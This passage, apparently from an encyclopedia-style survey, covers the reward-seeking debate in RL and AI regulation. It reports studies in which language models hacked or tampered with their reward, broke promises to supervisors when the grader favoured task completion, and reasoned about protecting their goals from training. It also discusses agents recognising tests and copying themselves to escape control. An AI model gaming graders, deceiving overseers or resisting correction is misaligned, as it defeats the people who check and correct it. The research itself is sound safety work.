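Other critics said the point was right but old. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which separates the objective used in training from the objective a trained network may come to pursue. Van Merwijk said the paper's account of deception would make no sense unless reward merely reinforces what a network already does. Turner objected that the paper still called the reward function a "base objective", and reported that some people who called the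 point obvious kept making similar mistakes. After rereading a related post, *Utility ≠ Reward*, Turner acknowledged that some people had understood the point earlier.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) raised the concern that a network could learn an unintended goal and behave well in training to keep it. A network that doesn't care about reward may therefore still be dangerous. If Turner's argument is correct, it rules out one route to catastrophe but not the others.

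### Agents that plan with a learned model

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the post saying that it addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", in which the agent does not use a learned model of the world to predict the consequences of its actions. The original text had suggested that the main lessons also applied to agents that do use such a model.

The limit matters because an agent can use a model in place of exploration. A robot might learn from ordinary experience that its reward depends on what the camera records. It could then predict that holding up the picture would yield a reward of 1, without ever having tried it. If it chooses the plan with the highest predicted reward, it will tamper at the first safe opportunity. The 2022 argument is about this kind of agent, and claims about policy gradients do not apply to it.

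But many agents that plan with a model don't score their plans that way. They use a learned value function, which estimates how good a situation is and is trained on past rewards. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug. Their brains' reward systems would respond strongly to it, but they don't take it because they judge that plan to be bad. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Similarly, a robot whose value function had been trained only on sorting might give the picture a low value, and would learn otherwise only by trying it.

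### Cohen's reply

Cohen answered Turner's post in 2023 on the podcast Hear This Idea. Cohen's main example was an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't have a fixed goal such as "collect coins", because the next game may reward something else. It has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what it should be doing. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward.

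Cohen also thought it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could maximise reward far better than any person without aiming to, and asked, "is that really going to happen without trying?" Cohen said some of the disagreement is only about words. Turner would say that a chess program just wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning at chess. Cohen prefers the second description because it shows how strong a bias the program needs to never consider another source of reward.

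Cohen replied that evolution is a slow and clumsy optimiser that is still adapting people. It also selects only on what happens, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. An RL algorithm with a model of the world can generate imaginary situations, including ones where an old rule of thumb stops working, and train the policy on those. Cohen therefore expects future algorithms to discard policies that fall short of maximal reward much faster than evolution has.

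Turner's rubbish-collecting robot violates the third assumption of the 2022 paper because it has an overwhelming bias towards one account of its purpose. Turner thinks that training usually produces such a bias, and that selecting for reward is not enough to produce an agent that aims at it. Cohen accepts that narrow systems can have the bias but denies that a very capable, general agent could keep it. Christiano denies that reward in practice will match the task well enough for training to leave such a robot unchanged.

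The video-game example is persuasive for agents that must learn new goals as they work, but less so for a language model that reads its task in plain words and never sees a score after training. Cohen expected agents that don't see their reward once deployed to be of limited value in some settings. But companies have sold many such systems, which can learn what a user wants from the request itself.

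### Varied training

Turner conceded in his post that if an agent trains on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, the skills specific to each task are strengthened only occasionally, but thinking about reward could be strengthened by every task. This concession later became important.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this into a mathematical model. It sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that reason about how the task is graded and those that don't. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score. The result of training depends on which kind scores better at first, which improves faster, and how much of each carries over between tasks. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills, more varied training makes that reasoning more likely to dominate. Enough variety can make up for a very low initial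 probability of reasoning about reward.

For example, suppose the robot trains in 1,000 warehouses at once, and a tendency to tamper learned in one carries over fully to the rest. At the average update per step, raising its chance of tampering from one in a million to 50% still takes 20 million steps in total, but only 20,000 in each warehouse. Habits that are useful in just one warehouse therefore have far less time to develop.

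*Physics of RL* lists several unrealistic assumptions, including that getting better at a task directly never helps an attempt that also reasons about grading. Commenters noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it has nothing to do with reward. Another simple model, *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, emphasises how much the result can depend on the strategies a system happens to try first, which is closer to Turner's view. Neither model is evidence about real systems, but both suggest that the answer depends on the training and could differ between a robot in one warehouse and a language model trained on thousands of tasks.

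### The "Era of Experience"

In 2025 the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience instead of from human text. The agents' rewards would come from measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy use. For example, if a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network would compute a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would be adjusted based on the user's satisfaction, so that a badly chosen reward could be corrected.

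Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agreed with the forecast but not with the plan. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could raise it by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching the agent off. If satisfaction is part of the reward, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes took the proposal to mean that user feedback selects among many possible reward functions, and argued that this doesn't help if all of them lead a capable agent to do something terrible.

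Silver had anticipated part of this objection. On a DeepMind podcast, he described an agent that makes too many paperclips, notices that people are distressed, and changes course. He also said that making such a system safe still needed a great deal of research. Byrnes answered that the agent could get the same reward by suppressing the signs of distress.

Developers can usually fix this behaviour today by switching the agent off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for a long time and to make these agents very profitable, but to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Rewarding only short-term results might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton wanted. Byrnes pointed out that the two welcomed strategies people don't understand, while their DeepMind colleagues had designed MONA to avoid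 such strategies.

Turner's 2023 note is a weak defense of Silver and Sutton's agents, because Byrnes expects them to resemble MuZero, a 2019 game-playing system that plans with a learned model. Cohen's argument is more pessimistic than Byrnes's paint-shaker example in one respect, because the agent has a reason to take over the camera even though the magic box measures exactly the right thing. Byrnes's examples require only that the measure be slightly wrong, as any step counter is. However, these examples describe what would earn the most reward, and Byrnes agrees that an agent may learn to value something else, but sees no reason to expect that to include people's welfare.

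### Hacking and tampering in language models

A model that exploits a flawed test or tampers with the program that scores it may be pursuing reward as a goal, or it may be repeating the kind of action that training reinforced. To show that it seeks reward, researchers need evidence that its behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded.

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether small forms of cheating lead to reward tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, in ways that ranged from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put it in a new situation where it could edit the code that computed its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. A model without this training never edited the code in 100,000 trials.

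The experiment showed that tampering can emerge without direct training, but it was rare in the models of the time, even after a curriculum designed to encourage it. The experiment could not show whether the model wanted reward or had learned a general habit of changing files in its own favour.

By 2025 exploiting tests had become common without such a curriculum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June of that year that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its reward in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, about 30%. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suspected the rates differed because the scoring code was visible to o3 in the research tasks. Some of the hacks interfered with the scoring, so they were also tampering. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such hack was what the user had wanted, its answer was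 no every time. Misunderstanding the task was therefore not the cause, which fits Cohen's view that an agent can know what people want and still do something else.

The problem persisted in later models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard set-up.

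In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to hack coding tasks, then trained it with RL on tasks, taken from Anthropic's own training, where those hacks worked. As it learned to hack, it also began to behave badly in tests unrelated to coding, and in some of them it interfered with human oversight.

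When the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting, it hacked just as much, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This is good evidence for part of Turner's view. The hacks and rewards were much the same with and without the instructions, yet the model learned different things from them, so reward alone did not determine what it became. The result is less reassuring about how models turn out, since the model without those instructions became worse in ways that nobody had rewarded.

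### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested reward-seeking more directly. A model that seeks reward behaves like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader, the program that scores its answers, rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

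They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a fictional situation. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set of documents and gave both copies the same programming tasks. If the first copy uses the compact style more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

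They avoided stating the preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted. Setting two parties against each other also solved a problem from early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, which then read only that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's leaning towards the grader. That is plausible,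 because the training did shift this version towards users, but it means the size of one model's result is less reliable than the difference between two models' results.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from an RL run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, though the increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. When the documents instead set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the results changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were merely better at absorbing documents.

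The most striking test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version swaps them. The model broke its promise this often:

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
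|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any documents, so most of the effect came from learning that the grader valued honesty. It could be honest, but that depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be graded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave similar results.

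The researchers also compared the ordinary gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to hack its reward. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to hack. Learning to exploit tests seems to go with a broader sensitivity to graders' preferences, at least in this model.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Turner's post, that reward-seeking is improbable without a specific story for how it would arise. They fit Christiano's prediction that more training would favour it. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model ignored the user's request. This behaviour is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, though the researchers picked the transcript as a vivid example.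 The trend comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues also use a broader definition than Turner's. It covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants approval only to protect some other goal, and their method can't distinguish them. The models also did not try to take permanent control of their reward. In Cohen's terms, the experiment shows that some trained systems form hypotheses about what is rewarded and act on them. The 2022 argument also requires that they plan far ahead and care more about the physical signal than about the grader's opinion.

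Other evidence comes from inside the models. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes, though neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell, so the representation was contributing to its performance. Turner is right that a network can earn reward without representing it, but Fable 5 did represent its grader.

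### Reasoning about training itself

Some models also reason about how training will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this in transcripts of routine tests on GLM-5.3, a language model, and call it "update-aware reasoning". The model reasoned this way without being asked, in tasks that didn't mention training. When deciding what to do, it sometimes took into account that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely later.

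It resembles Turner's prediction about the robot and its button. Turner expected a reflective agent to see reward as something that changes it, and to avoid rewards that would change it for the worse. GLM-5.3 reasoned similarly, without treating reward as something to maximise. But Højmark and Newman guess that this habit grew out of reward-seeking during RL, along with elaborate reasoning about what was being tested. OpenAI had seen such reasoning in its own models by the end of RL training focused on capabilities. The reasoning was sometimes so convoluted that researchers couldn't tell whether a model believed it was in training.

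If that guess is right, the two sides of the dispute may be describing different stages of the same process. A model would first learn to work out what its grader rewards, then use that understanding to protect its own goals. It might then seek reward in training only because a low reward would change those goals. GLM-5.3 protected goals that it seemed to believe its developers intended. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could protect them by the same reasoning, and they urge developers to look for such reasoning throughout training and publish what they find.

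## Press, Parliament and proposals for regulation (2022–2026)

The argument that an advanced agent would take control of its own reward appeared in *AI Magazine* on 29 August 2022. Within a month, news sites had presented it as a forecast that AI would wipe out humanity. In January 2023, Cohen and Osborne explained the argument to a committee of MPs. In 2024, Cohen and four new co-authors proposed a law against the agents it describes.

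Cohen, Hutter and Osborne wrote their own popular account for The Conversation, which kept the argument's conditions. They suggested banning agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people. They added that armed forces should not expect any advantage from such agents, because a weapon has to be directable as well as destructive. They also thought persuasion could work because few groups were trying to build very advanced RL agents.

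### The headlines

Cohen wrote on Twitter that "under the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". Most headlines omitted the conditions. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, also misattributed the quotation to a DeepMind scientist, although Cohen was a doctoral student at Oxford. Tangermann, in *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will "Likely" Annihilate Humankind*, mentioned the paper's assumptions only at the end. Das (2022), in *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*, used a milder headline but opened with "a high probability" that AI may wipe out humanity.

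A catastrophe can be unlikely overall even if it would be likely once somebody built a certain kind of agent. If building the agent would lead to catastrophe with 90% probability, and there were a 10% chance that anyone would build it, the probability of catastrophe by this route would be 9%. In a 2024 interview with Jakub Kraus for the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen said that the paper made no real claim about which agents people were likely to build.

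Even the University of Oxford account mentioned only two of the paper's six assumptions, probably the last two, that an agent could gain enough power and that it would beat people in a contest. These are easy to grant for a hypothetical superhuman agent. The account left out the more doubtful assumptions about how an agent learns what its reward depends on.

The only correction anyone publicly demanded concerned Google DeepMind. Motherboard, Vice's technology section, had run the headline "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity". According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove its name, saying that the journal had listed Hutter's DeepMind affiliation in error, that Hutter had worked on the paper only in a university role, and that the authors had requested corrections. Cohen asked for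 a similar change. Motherboard refused because its policy was to correct headlines only for factual errors.

The first half of the headline was accurate, since Hutter worked at DeepMind, but the second half was misleading because the paper does not say that AI will eliminate humanity. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions. Vice compared the episode to Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher whom the company fired in 2020 after demanding that she retract a paper on language models and take her name off it. The comparison is weak, because DeepMind asked only for a change of affiliation.

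### Evidence to the House of Commons

On 25 January 2023, Osborne, by video link, and Cohen, in person, were the first witnesses in a Commons inquiry into the governance of AI (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Osborne first advised MPs to consider each application of AI on its merits. He then told them about a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog started pushing children into the river and was soon rescuing them every other day.

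Osborne used a dog to illustrate reward hacking, and Cohen used a different dog to explain tampering. A dog trained with treats learns to do what its owner wants, but if it finds the treat cupboard, it can help itself. If someone goes into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats, the bear will probably take the bag. The training method is the same, but the outcome depends on whether the animal is strong enough to take over. Cohen said that a superhuman AI trained in this way "could kill everyone".

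Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, took this to mean that nobody could prevent it. Cohen replied that it could be prevented, but that "AI" was the wrong concept to regulate. He said the danger came from agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. Systems that only predict, including those that imitate people, could stay legal and would still be very valuable. Ordinary chess programs would also be excluded, because their programmers give them the rules instead of having them learn a model. When Crouch asked how anyone could regulate a black box, Cohen answered that regulators could examine the algorithm that produces the system instead of trying to read the finished network.

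Stephen Metcalfe, who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, asked whether people could "just pull the plug". Cohen agreed that they could today, but said that a system much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while they could still do so, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this "an unrealistic scenario" and asked about repeatability, meaning whether a system does what people want consistently enough for them to rely on it. Cohen thought this useful in some settings but not for ruling out a catastrophe. When the chair asked for his view, Osborne said he wanted "to endorse everything that Mr Cohen has said".

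Aaron Bell, another Conservative, compared the fear to earlier worries that the particle accelerator at CERN might accidentally end the universe. Cohen replied that when academics looked more closely, the concern about CERN went away but the concern about advanced AI remained. This was a rather weak answer, because many AI researchers had not reached that conclusion. A better answer is that physicists had evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused more energetic collisions than CERN's for billions of years without destroying the Earth, and nobody has a comparable record for agents smarter than people.

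Bell also doubted that every country would obey a global rule. Cohen asked the MPs to imagine a button on Mars that promises geopolitical dominance but kills everyone. If all countries understood this, none would race to press it. The analogy doesn't resolve Bell's doubt, since a government that thinks the button might work still has a reason to race. Osborne was more hopeful because countries had controlled nuclear weapons fairly well for decades, though he also said that a "massive AI arms race" was already under way. Gizmodo's *British doctoral student tells Parliament* attributed the nuclear comparison to Cohen.

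Katherine Fletcher, a biologist by training, suggested making AI systems aware that they depend on people for electricity and maintenance, and are therefore "beholden to a higher master". Cohen was less confident that anyone could write a rule to do this, and expected a sufficiently advanced agent to start considering the risk of power cuts without one. The 2022 paper's argument implies that the agent would then have a reason to take over the power supply.

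Neither witness gave a firm timetable. Cohen saw a small chance of superhuman AI within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60. He warned against confident predictions, recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

### What the committee and the government did

In August 2023, the committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. Existential risk was the last of its twelve "challenges". The committee quoted the button on Mars and cited Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons, but its discussion of existential risk did not mention the proposal to regulate long-term planners. The committee also noted that a shared inspection system would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge.

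The government's March 2023 white paper had already proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology, and called existential risks "high impact but low probability". Osborne's opening advice fits this approach, but Cohen's proposal does not, because a rule about how people use an agent would come too late if the agent could escape control during development.

According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee wanted a "tightly focused" AI bill in the King's Speech of November 2023. The speech did not include one. Bristows' *AI Governance Update* describes the government's reply that month, which included a new central team to monitor AI risks.

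In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy should focus mainly on "the here and now". The committee also doubted that a global regime for AI was realistic or even desirable. Both Oxford witnesses had been more hopeful.

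The committee departed most clearly from Cohen's testimony in its advice on black boxes. It told regulators to accept that some models will remain unexplainable and to prioritise testing their outputs. Cohen had said that testing would not help much against a system capable of a catastrophe. The committee mostly had ordinary uses in mind, but Manish Patel, who runs the healthcare company Jiva.ai, had given it a warning about those too. He described a program that seemed excellent at finding breast cancer in scans. When its developers investigated how it worked, they found that it was reading the diagnosis printed in a corner of each image.

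The new Labour government replied in January 2025 and agreed that AI-specific legislation was necessary, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to consult on binding rules. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes the government's plan to place requirements on "those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". This would regulate developers as well as users, but it would select models by how powerful they are rather than by their design.

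A year later, ministers were still relying on existing regulators, as a House of Lords exchange on 26 January 2026 shows (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). Concern about control had spread well beyond Oxford. In a Lords debate on 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026).

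### A ban on capable long-term planners

In April 2024 the journal *Science* published a more developed version of the proposal from the Commons hearing. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Cohen's co-authors were the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

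They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and prefer those it expects to better advance a given goal over a long period. RL agents with long planning horizons are the main example, but an agent can meet the definition without receiving any reward. Cohen told Kraus that some long-term planners could be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build one that could escape human control and would choose not to.

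The case for a ban rather than a licence conditional on safety tests is that the tests could not be trusted. If a test gives an agent a real opportunity to take over, the agent may succeed. If the opportunity is fake, an advanced agent may realise this and behave well until its developers release it.

Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that an agent is dangerous. Safe agents always pass the test. Dangerous ones fail it 90% of the time, unless they are able to recognise tests, in which case they always pass. The regulator's suspicion after a pass depends on how likely a dangerous agent is to have this ability:

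| Chance that a dangerous agent can recognise tests | Suspicion after one pass | After a very large number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | Close to 0% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

More tests of the same kind barely help in the second case and don't help in the third. Cohen told Kraus that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that a trick works on the best agents of the day, and none would be relevant to the first agent that recognizes the trick. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a position paper, adds that an agent might behave well until a date by which its developers will have released it, or misbehave only when its supervisors are not paying attention.

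This is a strong argument against relying on behaviour alone, but it is less conclusive against tests that also examine an agent's internal workings. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found and suppressed a model's internal representation of its grader. A regulator with a reliable method of this kind could tell whether an agent had recognised a test. Cohen had told MPs that inspecting a model's thoughts was less likely to succeed than regulating its design, and it is far from clear that inspection would work on an agent trying to defeat it.

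The ban would apply only above a certain capability level. Cohen suggested to Kraus listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the resources and type of training required to produce them. Testing for the abilities directly would have the same problem as testing for safety, because an agent that can hide its intentions may also hide what it can do, which is a good reason to control the resources as well. Cohen and colleagues proposed mandatory reporting and controls on production. For other countries, Cohen mentioned treaties with compliance checks, or restrictions on access to hardware.

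Cohen accepted that such a law would stop some harmless projects and that its boundary could not be very precise at first. Cohen thought the ban should loosen as researchers learned to tell safe planners from unsafe ones. If legislators would not pass such a law, Cohen thought export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the meantime.

### Type of algorithm or amount of computing power

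Many existing rules use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a rough measure of danger. Developers can calculate this number before training starts, and there is little room to argue about what it means. But it does not show what the computation was for. A limit on training compute and a ban on capable long-term planners would treat these systems differently:

| System | Compute limit | Ban on capable long-term planners |
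|---|---|---|
| Very large model that only imitates people | Covers it | Exempts it |
| Small planner for a warehouse | Exempts it | Exempts it as not capable enough |
| Very large long-term planner | Covers it | Forbids it |
| Dangerous planner that needs little computation | Misses it | Forbids it, if regulators recognise the danger |

Algorithms tend to become more efficient, so systems in the last row become easier to build, and regulators would have to keep lowering a compute limit to catch them. Cohen's proposal combines the two approaches, using the type of algorithm to decide which systems are of concern and compute as one "crude" sign of how capable they are. Cohen suggested to Kraus that the threshold might be anywhere from 10²⁰-something to 10³⁰-something operations, which shows how uncertain the threshold was in 2024.

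A rule based on design could also give developers a reason to choose safer training. MONA and ordinary RL might use the same amount of computation, but only ordinary RL trains a model's actions on their long-term results. An inspector with access to the training code could tell the two apart.

Language models are harder to classify. In 2024 Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text. That description fits less well as companies add more reinforcement learning, and the definition gives no obvious point at which an imitator becomes a long-term planner. A company could also describe a long project as a series of short tasks. Cohen had told MPs that terms like these were much easier to understand than "AI", but when Fletcher asked technology executives about "long-term planning algorithms" at a later hearing, Hugh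 Milward of Microsoft said he didn't know what one was.

The best-known laws on advanced AI classify systems by their use, the compute used to train them, or both. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses into four levels of risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law singles out long-term planners. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* also argues against computational scale as a measure, but proposes replacing it with how autonomously an agent operates.

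An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, concerned AI that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Cohen supported it but told Kraus that it was not really about loss of control. Opponents called even the risks it did cover speculative, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A ban on agents that nobody has yet built would presumably face more resistance.

### Critics outside the safety community

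Some commentators thought the idea was confused. In Mind Matters' *Oh, Not This Again* (2022), Denyse O'Leary objected that the scenario requires an algorithm to "want" something, and that nobody had explained how a program doing calculations would acquire wants. The 2022 argument does not require wants in this sense, because an agent that calculates which plan brings the most reward and then carries it out will behave as the paper describes whether or not it has feelings. Turner's doubt that training produces such an agent is a better objection.

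Others thought that AI was too weak. In *AI is not nearly as sophisticated as you think it is*, an article in the online magazine *spiked*, Orlowski ridiculed Fletcher's questions about long-term planners. Orlowski wrote that no AI model was "even remotely capable" of long-term planning, and cited Osborne's evidence that the best programs failed at problems a child could solve. Osborne's example was that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper using only scissors and a sticking plaster.

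This was a fair description of chatbots in early 2023, but later models solve puzzles like Osborne's easily. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves making and revising a plan. This is still well short of the planning over years that the 2022 argument concerns.

Orlowski also wrote that the machine "follows our instructions, not the other way around". OpenAI's o3 is a counterexample, because it hacked its reward although it could tell that the user did not want this. Orlowski's point about copying is stronger. An AI model is much larger than a computer virus and needs powerful hardware, and whoever runs the server might notice it. But an agent that can use a computer can copy files, so its ability to spread depends on its access to its own code and to suitable machines, and on how well people are watching.

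Orlowski also quoted Cohen telling the committee that he could not think of an example of AI replacing workers instead of helping them. Osborne had given one a few minutes later. He said that in 2013 he and a colleague had predicted that the work of fashion models was highly automatable, and people laughed, but firms were now selling digital models to fashion brands.

Other critics argued that AI was already doing harm and that talk of extinction drew attention away from this. Khadijah Abdurahman, who directs the We Be Imagining project at Columbia University, said in response to the 2022 paper that extinction by a superintelligent AI "seems like a fear of God", and was more concerned about algorithms in the American child welfare system that subject Black families to more surveillance. The committee's interim report quotes a similar complaint from Joelle Pineau, then head of AI research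 at Meta, that a focus on human-level AI "takes the oxygen out of the room" for other discussions.

Cohen told Kraus that academics often say they are more worried about one problem than another without giving any reason to dismiss the second. This complaint is reasonable if that is the whole argument, but Abdurahman and Pineau also made a claim about limited attention, which can be true even if the danger is real.

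In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). But a speaker quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* complained that the committee's report gave existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs. At the 2023 hearing, Cohen and Osborne spent much of their time on present harms, such as biased data, hiring and wrongful arrest. The only specific use of AI that Osborne suggested outlawing was police facial recognition.

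## Systems that imitate or predict instead of planning (2022–2026)

Cohen's proposed ban on capable long-term planners would still allow systems that only imitate people or make predictions. That exemption makes sense only if such systems are much safer than planners. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* and proved limits on how far it departs from the person it copies. Cohen and Hutter later argued that advanced imitators in general would probably not cause human extinction. Yoshua Bengio's research programme, which Cohen has taken part in, uses similar mathematics but aims to explain human behaviour instead of imitating it.

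### Asking when the models disagree

A small mistake can take an imitator into a situation that its demonstrator never faced, where it is likely to make bigger mistakes. Earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that the environment restarts, for example that a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption and let the imitator keep learning from the demonstrator while it works.

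The imitator has a set of models of the demonstrator, each of which assigns a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. It updates the models' weights whenever the demonstrator acts. Starting from the heaviest model, it keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The imitator's probability of taking each action is the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

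Suppose the warehouse robot imitates a worker who either fetches a parcel or tidies a shelf, and it has kept two models:

| | Fetch | Tidy | Ask the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model of the worker | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second model of the worker | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the first model is correct, the worker tidies 30% of the time when asked. The total probability of tidying is then 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.39, which is 1.3 times what it would be with the worker in charge. An ordinary Bayesian imitator weighting the two models equally would tidy with probability 0.45, or 1.5 times the worker's rate. More generally, if the true model is among those kept and the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely. The imitator also never takes an action by itself if any kept model assigns it zero probability. The pessimistic agent of 2020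 plans for the worst case in a similar way, but with rewards instead of action probabilities.

These factors multiply over time. If θ stayed at 0.3 for ten steps, an event could become almost 14 times as likely. The imitator therefore stays close to the demonstrator only if it needs to ask less and less often, and Cohen and colleagues prove that it does:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

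Here A is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator-model. The imitator may never completely stop asking, but θ has to shrink for the sum to stay finite. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never discards the true model. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, that probability is at least 99%, but with two actions the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵. A smaller α makes the imitator safer but loosens the limit on asking further.

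The last theorem concerns bad events. Let p be the probability that the demonstrator would cause some bad event within t steps, and let S be the right-hand side of the formula above. For extremely small p, the probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true model still among those kept, is at most roughly

t² × S / (ln(1/p))³

This limit goes to zero as p does, but very slowly. With the numbers above, p would have to be below about 1 in 10⁷³⁰⁰⁰ for the limit to fall under 1, even for a single step. The theorem also assumes that the environment responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle without restarts, but it doesn't provide a safety margin that an engineer could use.

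In a simulation, the imitator did much better than the formula's limit. The demonstrator was a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients, each of whom would quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit. The formula limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this set-up, but the actual sum can't have averaged more than about 487.

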